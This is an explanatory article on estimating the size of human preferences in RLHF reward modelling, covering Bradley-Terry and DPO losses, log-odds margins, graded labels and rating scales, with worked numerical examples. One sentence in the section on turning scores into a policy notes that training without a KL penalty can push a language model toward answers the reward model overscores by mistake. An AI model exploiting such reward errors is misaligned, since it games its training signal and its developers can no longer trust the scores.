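# Recovering preference margins from ratings and comparisons in reward modelling

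## Reward models, preference labels and margins

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. It relies on a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to give any answer to a prompt a numerical score. Most of these judgements are comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The pick doesn't record how much better that answer is. An annotator who finds it slightly clearer gives the same label as one who finds the other answer dangerous. Recovering a preference margin means estimating the size of that difference as a real number, from picks, ratings or other evidence people can provide.

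### Training on pairs

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers.

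*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, takes a real example of the middle step from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

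The reward model that learns from such pairs is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), has been replaced with a small linear layer. The new layer turns the model's internal representation of the whole answer into one number, written $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

Something has to connect these scores with the picks, and the most common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It is the assumption that the probability of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the reward difference:

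$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers of equal reward each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The curve $\sigma$ is the link function, which is assumed to turn a reward difference into a probability of choice, and other curves are possible. With enough repeated judgements of one pair, an analyst could invert the curve to get the margin from how often each answer was chosen.

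Training then looks for scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points higher than the Zuma answer, the loss on that pair is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the Zuma answer scores 2 points higher. Each training step increases the gap between the two scores by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma$ of the current gap, so the gap changes most for pairs in the wrong order and very little for pairs already well separated in the right order.

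### From scores to a language model

In the third step the language model becomes what reinforcement learning calls a policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$: the probability of producing answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers choose the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that price, as Liu and colleagues point out, training can drive the policy into regions where the reward model is wrong and its scores are high by mistake.

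The exact solution to this problem is to multiply each old probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. For two answers to the same prompt, this multiplies the odds of producing the first rather than the second by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a difference of 2 multiplies them by about 55. The size of the reward difference therefore directly affects training, even when the labels recorded only which answer was preferred.

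Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the same equation for the reward and obtained

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training. The full solution has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers. They put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trained the language model on preference pairs directly. The result contains an implicit reward. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training has tripled the probability of one answer and cut the other to a third. The implicit rewards of the two answers then differ by $0.1 \times \ln 9$, or about 0.22.

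### Reward difference, margin and margin term

"Margin" has several meanings in reward modelling. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses it for the gap between two known rewards in a simulation, while Lambert uses it for a number in the loss function. Using three separate names avoids confusion.

The reward difference between two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt $x$ is $r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$, where $r^*$ is the true value of an answer to the people concerned. Nobody observes this difference. A margin is any real-valued estimate of it. The simplest way to get one is to score both answers with a trained reward model and subtract one score from the other.

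A margin term is a number $m$ that developers subtract from the reward difference in the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m)$. The reward model must then separate the two answers by $m$ more to reach the same loss.

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer is truly worth 1.5 more than the Zuma answer. A reward model that scores them 0.9 and −0.3 gives a margin of 1.2, which is 0.3 too small. The developers may have trained the model with a margin term of 3 on this pair because an annotator chose the strongest preference category, to which they had assigned the number 3. That 3 is a training setting, and whether it also estimates anything has to be tested empirically because it can't be determined from the loss.

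### How annotators record a judgement

Most of the data uses one of three label formats. The table shows the South African pair in each. Only the binary label comes from PRISM, and the other two labels are invented examples.

| Format | What the annotator records | The example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | Which of the two answers is better | The Ramaphosa answer |
| Graded label | One of a few ordered categories for the pair | "The Ramaphosa answer is much better" |
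| Rating | A score for each answer on its own | Ramaphosa answer 4, Zuma answer 0, on a scale from 0 to 4 |

Graded scales differ in how many levels they have and whether they allow a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction. They left out ties so that annotators would look closely at small differences instead of staying neutral, though annotators could still mark both answers as invalid. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's language model, uses four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. He also notes that most developers discard the grades before training and keep only which answer was preferred.

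Two datasets of ratings come up often in this field. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and at least three people rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. HelpSteer2-Preference has graded labels for the same pairs, so the two formats can be compared directly. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), an AI model rather than human annotators gave answers an overall score and several finer ones. Ratings like these are easy to convert into pairs. According to Lambert, a common recipe for UltraFeedback takes the highest-rated answer to a prompt as the chosen one and a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one.

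None of the three formats provides a reward difference. Categories such as "better" are ordered, and a rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 3, but equal steps on the scale do not necessarily represent equal differences in value.

### Why the size matters

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) opens with an AI system that must choose between a safe action, which is always mediocre, and a risky one, which is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. For example, the safe action might be worth 0.6, while the risky one is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and goes wrong with probability 0.1.

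If going wrong is worth −5, the risky answer has an expected value of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$, and the system should choose the safe option. If going wrong is worth −2, the expected value is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, and the system should choose the risky answer. In both cases, the good outcome ranks first, the safe one second and the bad one third. An annotator who always picks the better of two outcomes would therefore give identical binary labels in both cases, and the system could not learn which case it is in from any number of such labels.

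The choice depends on the ratio of two reward differences. Taking the risk gives a higher expected reward when the drop from safe to bad is less than nine times the gain from safe to good, because a good outcome is nine times as likely as a bad one. The gain is 0.4 in both cases. The drop is 5.6 in the first case, which is 14 times the gain, and 2.6 in the second, which is 6.5 times the gain.

A language model may seldom face an explicit gamble, and if it could give the best answer to every prompt, it would need only the order of the answers. Kaufmann and colleagues agree that order is enough when outcomes are certain. They add that knowing how much better one answer is than another helps even then, because it gives information about pairs that nobody compared. For example, if A is far better than C and only slightly better than B, then B is better than C.

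The objection also depends on training being able to improve responses to every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% of the prompts had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss fell. Loss is only a proxy for quality, but this suggests that improving responses to some prompts makes responses to others worse. They illustrate why this matters with two models and three prompts. Model A removes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, even though its improvements total only 0.4 against Model A's 100.

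### What counts as recovery

Values have no natural zero and no natural unit, so it would be unreasonable to ask for $r^*$ itself. A sensible standard is that the recovered rewards should lead to the same decisions. Whitfill and Slocum give the exact condition. Let the value of a policy be its expected reward added up over prompts:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Their Theorem A.2 is that two reward functions $r^{(1)}$ and $r^{(2)}$ rank all policies identically if and only if

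$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a\, r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

The scale factor $a$ is one number for all prompts. The offset $b(x)$ can be a different number for every prompt.

The offset doesn't change how policies compare. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one, so adding $b(x)$ to every answer's reward adds exactly $b(x)$ to every policy's value. The common factor scales all values equally, so it also preserves the ranking of policies. A separate factor for each prompt can change that ranking, even though it preserves the order of answers within each prompt. For example, dividing the rewards on the medical prompt by 1,000 and leaving the other two prompts unchanged shrinks Model A's advantage from 100 to 0.1. This is less than Model B's advantage of 0.4, so Model B now ranks first.

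Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by an offset that depends on the prompt give the same Bradley-Terry probabilities and the same best policy in the training problem with the KL penalty. Scale affects the best policy when $\beta$ is fixed, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer who recovers margins in an unknown unit therefore has to tune $\beta$ to suit.

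Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot be compared across prompts because adding any function of the prompt to the reward gives an equivalent reward, as Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2*. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. Such a dataset gives no basis for concluding that a poem with a score of 3 is better than a program with a score of 2.

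Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt removes the offset, which leaves only the reward differences within prompts to recover. These can be in any unit, as long as it is shared across prompts and differences of all sizes. Changing the shared unit does not affect the ratios of 14 and 6.5 in the safe-or-risky case, but measuring small differences in one unit and large differences in another would.

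### Measures of success

The usual test of a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of pairs kept out of training on which the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. *RewardBench* (2024), a standard public benchmark for this, contains prompts across chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also measures accuracy, but it uses new human prompts and is harder, with models scoring about 20 points lower on average.

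Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, whereas Pearson and Spearman correlations also use information about size. Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang et al.) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.90 between the graded preference for a pair and the difference between its two helpfulness ratings. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures only how closely the two lists agree on the order of the pairs.

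Suppose three pairs have true reward differences of 0.1, 1 and 5, and a reward model gives them margins of 1, 2 and 3. The model's accuracy is 100%, and the Spearman correlation between its margins and the true differences is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.94, even though the largest true difference is fifty times the smallest and the largest margin is only three times the smallest.

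## What binary comparisons reveal about the size of a preference

How often people choose one answer over another can indicate how much better it is, even though a single choice can't. This is possible because people are inconsistent. If they always picked the better answer, a thousand labels on one pair would carry no more information than one. But two annotators may disagree about the same pair, or one annotator may change their mind a week later, and such reversals should be more common when the answers are close in value. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), a paper on the theory of choice, the probability of picking the worse option falls as the difference in utility grows, and that difference represents the intensity of the preference.

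### Margins as log-odds

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference $d$ produces a choice rate $p = \sigma(d)$. Solving for the difference gives

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. If 88 of 100 annotators choose the first answer, the odds are 88 to 12 and the margin is $\log(88/12)$, or about 2.0.

Choice rates bunch together near the top of the curve. Doubling the difference from 2 to 4 raises the choice rate by ten percentage points, while doubling it again to 8 raises it by less than two. Very large differences are therefore hard to tell apart from large ones, and the number of comparisons needed to measure them rises steeply.

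With $n$ labels on one pair, the observed rate varies around the true one with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A small error in the rate becomes an error $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large in the log-odds. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the margin:

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The table applies this formula to a target standard error of 0.2, which puts most estimates within 0.4 of the true value. The last column gives the chance that five independent annotators all choose the better answer.

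| Reward difference | Choice rate | Labels needed on the pair | Chance that all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | about 110 | 9% |
| 2 | 88% | about 240 | 53% |
| 4 | 98% | about 1,400 | 91% |

Nobody buys 1,400 labels for one pair of chatbot answers. With five labels, a 3–2 split gives an estimated margin of 0.41 and a 4–1 split gives 1.39. If all five agree, the estimate is infinite, which happens more than half the time at a true difference of only 2. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a true choice rate of 80%, which can easily look like 100% in a handful of labels. At that rate, five annotators would all choose the same answer about a third of the time.

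Analysts can avoid infinite margins by capping the rates. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), for instance, truncates choice probabilities before taking log-odds. The cap then determines the margin for every unanimous pair. With the same five labels, a cap of 95% gives a margin of 2.9, 99% gives 4.6 and 99.9% gives 6.9.

### The choice of curve

The logarithm in these calculations comes from the logistic link function, which is an assumption about noise. Suppose an annotator perceives the true reward difference plus some random error, and picks the first answer whenever the total is positive. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that if the perceived difference follows a logistic distribution centred on the true one, the choice rates are exactly those of Bradley-Terry. If the error is normally distributed instead, the link function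 is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's model, one of the Gaussian-noise models in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

If people choose the preferred answer 75% of the time in one pair and 98% of the time in another, the logistic curve gives margins of 1.10 and 3.89, so the second preference is 3.5 times as strong as the first. The normal curve gives 0.67 and 2.05, a ratio of 3.0. The smaller numbers don't matter, because the unit is arbitrary, but the change in the ratio can reverse a decision. For example, Model A might be better on one prompt, where people choose its answer 99% of the time, and Model B on four prompts, where people choose its answers 75% of the time. Under the logistic curve, Model A's advantage is 4.6 and Model B's advantages total 4.4, so Model A comes out ahead. Under the normal curve, the same choice rates give 2.3 and 2.7, so Model B comes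 out ahead.

Chains of comparisons are one way to test the curve. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the margin between A and C is the sum of the two margins, and the logistic curve predicts that they will choose A over C 90% of the time. The normal curve predicts 91%. Estimating the third rate with a standard error of half the gap between these predictions takes about 2,800 labels, before allowing for any error in the first two rates. The curves differ more at extreme rates, but testing them there also takes more labels.

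Whitfill and Slocum offer a different kind of evidence against the logistic curve. They asked annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, and found that the stated amounts were more peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their distribution pools payments over thousands of different pairs, while the Bradley-Terry assumption concerns the noise in repeated judgements of the same pair. Real variation between pairs could give the pooled amounts almost any shape.

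Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that training with a wrong curve can also bias the inferred rewards and misalign the resulting policy. His methods leave the curve unrestricted, but they do so by learning the policy directly and keeping the reward implicit, so they are of limited help to someone who wants the margins.

If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce those rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry training then finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, those scores are equal, so the trained model gives every pair a margin of 0, even though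 each pair on its own would get a margin of 1.1.

Pukdee and colleagues ran a simulation with known true scores, in which they altered the choice rates so that no Bradley-Terry model could fit them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice rates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the model's assumption held. The learned scores were about equally accurate in both cases, so a developer could not detect the misfit from the scores alone. Pukdee and colleagues suggest being suspicious of datasets in which someone wrote the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because Bradley-Terry suits data in which the two answers arise independently given the prompt.

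### One label per pair

Most preference data contains far fewer than five labels per pair. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the vast majority of datasets used a single rater or released only the aggregated result. With one label, the observed choice rate is always 0% or 100%, so its log-odds are infinite for every pair.

The training loss has the same problem, because widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores always reduces it. Widening the gap from 2 to 4, for instance, cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. A model that already orders every training pair correctly can keep lowering its loss by repeatedly doubling all its scores.

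Multiplying every reward gap by the same constant would do no harm, because it only changes the unit. But binary comparisons also leave the ratios between gaps undetermined. Suppose a model can set the gap for each pair independently, starting from zero. Every pair has one label and the same loss function, so each training step widens every gap by the same amount. Whenever training stops, a pair whose responses differ by a comma has the same margin as a pair in which one response gives a lethal dosage.

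Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show how this affects DPO. They used three possible answers and one label for each of the three pairs, with labels that ranked the answers consistently. They trained a policy over these answers for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment ten times. DPO ended up giving the winning answer all of the probability, however strong they made the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When the reward difference is infinite, the odds factor $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$ from the training problem is infinite for any finite $\beta$, so the penalty can't keep the policy close to the reference model.

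They argue that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less from this because the reward model usually underfits. Regularisation, meaning any device that discourages extreme solutions, stops its scores from reaching the infinite values that would minimise the loss. But regularisation then helps to set the size of the margin. Suppose developers add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}d^2$ to the loss on a single pair with gap $d$. For the same label, the penalised loss is lowest at a gap of 1.6 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and at 3.4 when $\lambda = 0.01$.

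Their own remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with a squared error. It trains the model towards a difference of exactly ½ in DPO's implicit reward on each labelled pair. This achieves their aim of keeping the policy near the reference model when the penalty is strong. The drawback for recovering margins is that every pair gets the same target. If a pair has many labels, the targets average to $p - \tfrac12$, so choice rates of 75% and 98% give 0.25 and 0.48, a ratio of 1.9, which is lower than under either the logistic or the normal curve.

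### Borrowing strength from similar pairs

Real reward models can't set the reward gap for each pair of answers independently, which is why a single label per pair can provide information about the size of a preference. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and rejected answers, and every pair that differs in a feature helps to estimate that feature's weight.

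A reward model can learn a finite margin from binary comparisons without seeing any pair twice. For example, annotators might label 1,000 pairs once each, with a different prompt for every pair. In each pair, one answer cites a source and the other doesn't, but the two are otherwise alike. If annotators choose the answer with the source 880 times, the best weight on citing a source is $\log(880/120)$, or about 2.0. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that standard RLHF has to rely entirely on generalisation between comparisons to learn the strength of a preference.

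The calculation assumes that a source is worth the same on every prompt. Suppose it is worth nothing on half of them, where people want a joke or a poem, and 4 on the other half, where they want medical facts. The choice rates are then 50% and 98%, which average to 74%. A model with a single weight for sources would assign a margin of 1.05 to every pair, which is too high for the jokes and poems, too low for the medical questions, and about half the true average of 2. A model with richer features could separate the two kinds of prompt, but the more finely it divides the data, the fewer labels it has for estimating each margin.

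Pukdee and colleagues give a more general account of when borrowing works. Their bound on the error in the margins depends on a quantity they call connectivity. This is the smallest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward models, of the difference in their margins on the training pairs to the difference in their scores on the answers that matter at test time. The score difference is measured after removing any offset that depends only on the prompt. When connectivity is close to zero, two reward models can have nearly the same margins on the pairs the annotators compared and still score the test answers differently, so the labels can't determine which model is right.

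Even in favourable conditions, score estimates can improve slowly as comparisons are added. The simulations used 16 prompts and 16 possible answers, with true scores between −1 and 1. The typical error in the estimated scores fell from 0.24 with 128 comparisons to 0.10 with 131,072. The larger dataset has more than 60 comparisons for each distinct pair, far more repetition than human preference data usually contains.

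They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them on prompts from UltraFeedback, using another reward model's ranking as the correct order. The average margins ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. If margins are log-odds, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a margin of 8.8 implies that the preferred response is chosen more than 99.9% of the time. Yet the models ordered only 74% to 82% of the test pairs correctly, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption, although an average can hide many small margins. Larger margins also did not reliably accompany higher accuracy. The model trained on SHP, a dataset of human preferences, had the smallest average margin and the second-highest accuracy.

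### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum go further and prove that no method can make up for the missing information if the labels record only the direction of each preference. They consider a developer who has preferences over whole language models and wants the best one from a set of feasible models. The preferences satisfy four standard conditions from decision theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Preferences meet these conditions exactly when they rank models by expected reward, added up over prompts.

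The data is a list of any length. Each entry contains a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the developer prefers. No algorithm can use such data to find the most preferred model for every possible set of feasible models and every possible preference (Theorem 4.1).

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, Model 2 gives the better answer to the second, and they are otherwise the same. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt. The first developer values the improvement on the first prompt at 5 and the improvement on the second at 1, so for them Model 1 is better by 4. For the second developer the values are reversed, so Model 2 is better by 4.

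Both developers give the same label to every pair of answers, so their datasets are identical. An algorithm choosing between the same two feasible models must therefore return the same model for both developers. It will fail one of them, because the first needs Model 1 and the second needs Model 2. More labels don't help, because the two datasets would still be identical.

The theorem covers RLHF, DPO and any future method that uses the same kind of data. It shows that these methods can't guarantee a good choice, though they may still choose well in most cases. For instance, if one model is better on every prompt, the direction of each preference is enough to identify it.

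### Why the log-odds route survives

The theorem does not contradict the log-odds formula, which extracts margins from binary choices, because the two make different assumptions about how labels arise. In the theorem, the developer's preference fixes the label, so asking again produces the same one. The log-odds formula uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each label is a random draw whose probability depends on the reward difference.

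Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two developers' datasets would differ. A difference of 5 means the better answer is chosen 99% of the time, and a difference of 1 means 73%. With 100 labels per prompt, the first developer's data would contain about 99 choices for the better answer on the first prompt and about 73 on the second. The counts would be reversed for the second developer. An algorithm could easily distinguish the two datasets, so the step in the proof that relies on identical data no longer holds.

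This solution requires repeated comparisons. With only one label per prompt, the better answer will most likely win both times. That result has a 73% probability for either developer, so it gives no reason to favour one over the other. Whitfill and Slocum accept that repeated choices could reveal margins in theory, but object that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair. Generalisation can replace repetition only if the model correctly identifies which pairs have similar reward differences.

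Some decisions also require knowing the link function. The two developers only need to know that a higher choice rate means a larger difference, because each model wins on only one prompt. In the earlier example, a 99% choice rate on one prompt is weighed against 75% on four, so the result depends on the shape of the link function and not only on the order of the differences.

*Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023), a work on the theory of choice, shows that when people choose between options with some randomness, its representation of choice rates determines the options' utilities up to an additive constant, and therefore the differences between them. If people always choose one option over another, the rates determine only which ranks higher. A dangerous medical answer that no annotator ever prefers falls into this second case, so the labels would be the same whether it was somewhat worse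 than the alternative or a thousand times worse. Even where people do disagree, how often they choose an option may not measure how important the choice is.

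## What a rating scale records and what it loses

Binary labels show the size of a preference only through how often people disagree, and most pairs get only one label. With graded labels and ratings, annotators can record how much better an answer is, which gives information about size. But they have to fit a judgement of any size into a few categories, and they don't all do this in the same way.

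### Cutting a continuous judgement into categories

A common statistical model of graded labels assumes that the annotator forms a continuous judgement, and that the label depends on which thresholds the judgement falls between. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to the reward difference between two answers, with a middle category for answers of roughly equal value and an open-ended category at each extreme. The table shows one direction of such a scale, with invented thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

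| Perceived reward difference | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Tie |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Slightly better |
| 1.5 to 3 | Better |
| Above 3 | Much better |

The scale records differences of 1.6 and 2.9 as "better", though one is nearly twice the other. A developer who assumes the midpoint of 2.25 is never wrong by more than 0.75. The scale also records differences of 3.1 and 9 as "much better", but that category has no upper end, so whatever single number the developer assumes, there is no limit to how wrong it could be.

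The information lost at the top of the scale can change a decision. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, the risk was worth taking only if the drop from safe to bad was less than 3.6, which is nine times the gain. An annotator would give the same label to a drop of 3.1, which justifies the risk, and a drop of 9, which doesn't.

A tie loses both the direction and the size of the preference. Afsharrad and colleagues' middle category also combines answers that seem about equal with cases where the annotator is unsure. Someone who can't follow either of two proofs may record a tie even if one proof is worthless. Removing the tie, as Wang and colleagues did in HelpSteer2-Preference, forces annotators to choose a direction. But "slightly better" then covers everything from 0 to 1.5, and an annotator with no preference has to guess.

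Noise reduces some of these losses. Suppose the annotator's impression is the true difference plus the logistic error that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A pair with a true difference of 1.6 then gets the label "much better" about 20% of the time, and a pair with a difference of 2.9 gets it almost half the time. Repeated labels could therefore distinguish two differences that fall in the same category. They could also distinguish 3.1 from 9, but they could hardly distinguish 9 from 12, because annotators would choose "much better" for both more than 99% of the time.

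### Why category numbers are not distances

Developers often convert the categories to numbers so that they can add up the ratings. Suppose annotators compare a new policy with the old one on three prompts, and they label its answers "significantly better" once and "slightly worse" twice. If a significant difference counts as 3 and a slight one as 1, the new policy scores $3-1-1=+1$ and wins. If they count as 1.5 and 1, it scores $-0.5$ and loses. Both sets of numbers preserve the order of the categories. The result depends on whether one significant improvement outweighs two slight losses, and nobody asked the annotators that question.

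Economists have argued about the same problem in happiness surveys, where people describe themselves as "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) worked out when such answers determine which of two groups is happier on average, and concluded that the necessary conditions are unlikely ever to hold. In nine prominent areas of happiness research, they reversed the standard results using transformations they considered plausible.

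A little algebra shows when relabelling can reverse a comparison of means. Let $\Delta_k$ be the gap between the numbers assigned to categories $k$ and $k+1$, and let $S_A(k)$ be the share of group A's labels above category $k$. If every label in a category counts the same, then

$$\text{mean}_A - \text{mean}_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Delta_k\,\big[S_A(k)-S_B(k)\big].$$

The numbers assigned to the ratings only have to preserve their order, so the gaps between them can be any positive values. If A has the larger share above every cut, every term is positive and no relabelling can put B ahead. If A leads at some cuts and B at others, an analyst can reverse the result by widening the gaps at the cuts where the group that is behind overall has the larger share.

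In the example, the new policy leads a policy that ties with the old one on all three prompts, but assigning different numbers to the labels could reverse that lead. One third of the new policy's labels are above "tie", compared with none of the other policy's, but only one third are at "tie" or above, compared with all of the other policy's. If the new policy's other two labels had been "slightly better", it would have won under any numbers that preserve the order of the labels.

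Fitting thresholds with a statistical model doesn't remove the problem, because the model has to assume how the underlying values are distributed. Bond and Lang show this for the ordered probit model, which assumes a normal distribution. For example, a fitted model might give Model A's improvements a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and Model B's a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts Model A ahead. Replacing every value $v$ with $e^v$ preserves the order of the values, but the means become $e^{0.5+1/2}\approx 2.7$ and $e^{0.3+4/2}\approx 10$, which puts Model B ahead. The transformed model fits the labels equally well if the thresholds are transformed in the same way.

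How much this matters depends on how unevenly people space the categories. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to place the eleven numbers on a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. They measured uneven spacing as the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value, which gives 0 for equal gaps and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average in their preferred estimate was 0.17, so most people's spacing was fairly even.

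They then recalculated the results of 73 published papers on wellbeing. About a quarter of the estimates could change sign if the scale points were spaced as unevenly as people plausibly space them, and about 60% could if any order-preserving numbers were allowed. Ratios between estimates were more fragile than signs. For instance, even mildly uneven spacing could substantially change the effect of unemployment relative to that of income.

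That is a problem for recovering margins, where the aim is to recover ratios. The evidence on spacing may also be too favourable for preference labels, because Kaiser and Lepinteur's respondents used a numbered scale with two fixed ends, while a label like "much better" is unnumbered and has no upper limit.

### Rating answers singly or grading the pair

A margin calculated by subtracting one rating from another contains the rounding errors of both. Suppose an annotator using HelpSteer2's 0-to-4 scale rounds each impression to the nearest whole number. Answers worth 2.6 and 3.4 both get a 3, so the margin is 0 although the true difference is 0.8. Answers worth 3.4 and 3.6 get a 3 and a 4, so the margin is 1 although the true difference is only 0.2.

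The scale also loses differences at its ends, where two excellent answers both get the top rating of 4 even if one is clearly better. The margin also contains the random errors of both ratings. If these errors are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the margin's error is $\sqrt2$ times that of a single rating.

Grading the pair requires only one rounding and lets the annotator concentrate on how the answers differ. But the order of the answers on the screen can affect the choice, which is why the evaluation in *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, shuffles them. Grades can also be inconsistent. An annotator might grade A above B, B above C and C above A, whereas if margins come from subtracting ratings, the margins of A over B and B over C always add up to the margin of A over C. A grade also doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are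 terrible.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares pairwise judgements with single-item ratings, using expert judgements of aesthetic quality. Individual annotators' rankings had Spearman correlations with the consensus of 0.78 to 0.92 when the annotators judged pairs, and 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items singly. The advantage of pairs is modest and concerns only the order of the items.

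Wang and colleagues found a close correlation between the two formats for AI answers, which suggests that the formats measure much the same thing. But both scales have a top category, so neither can record the full size of a difference that exceeds its range. The correlation therefore can't show whether the largest differences were preserved.

The strength of a preference doesn't always affect the conclusion. The annotators for Command A scored both answers from 1 to 5 and then chose one of five categories to compare them, including a tie. Counting the strength of the preferences, instead of only wins, ties and losses, did not change the ranking of the models.

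### Annotators who use the scale differently

Some annotators avoid the ends of a rating scale, while others use mostly the ends. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of each annotator's scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparing pairs did not entirely remove such individual habits. Some annotators never recorded a tie, while one recorded ties for 25.7% of pairs.

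If the same annotator rates both answers, subtracting one rating from the other removes the effect of generosity, because an annotator who adds a point to everything adds it to both ratings. If different people rate the two answers, the extra point stays in the margin. Subtraction also can't correct for how widely someone spreads their scores. One annotator might give two answers a 1 and a 5, and another might give the same answers a 2 and a 4, so the recorded margin is 4 or 2 depending on who rated them.

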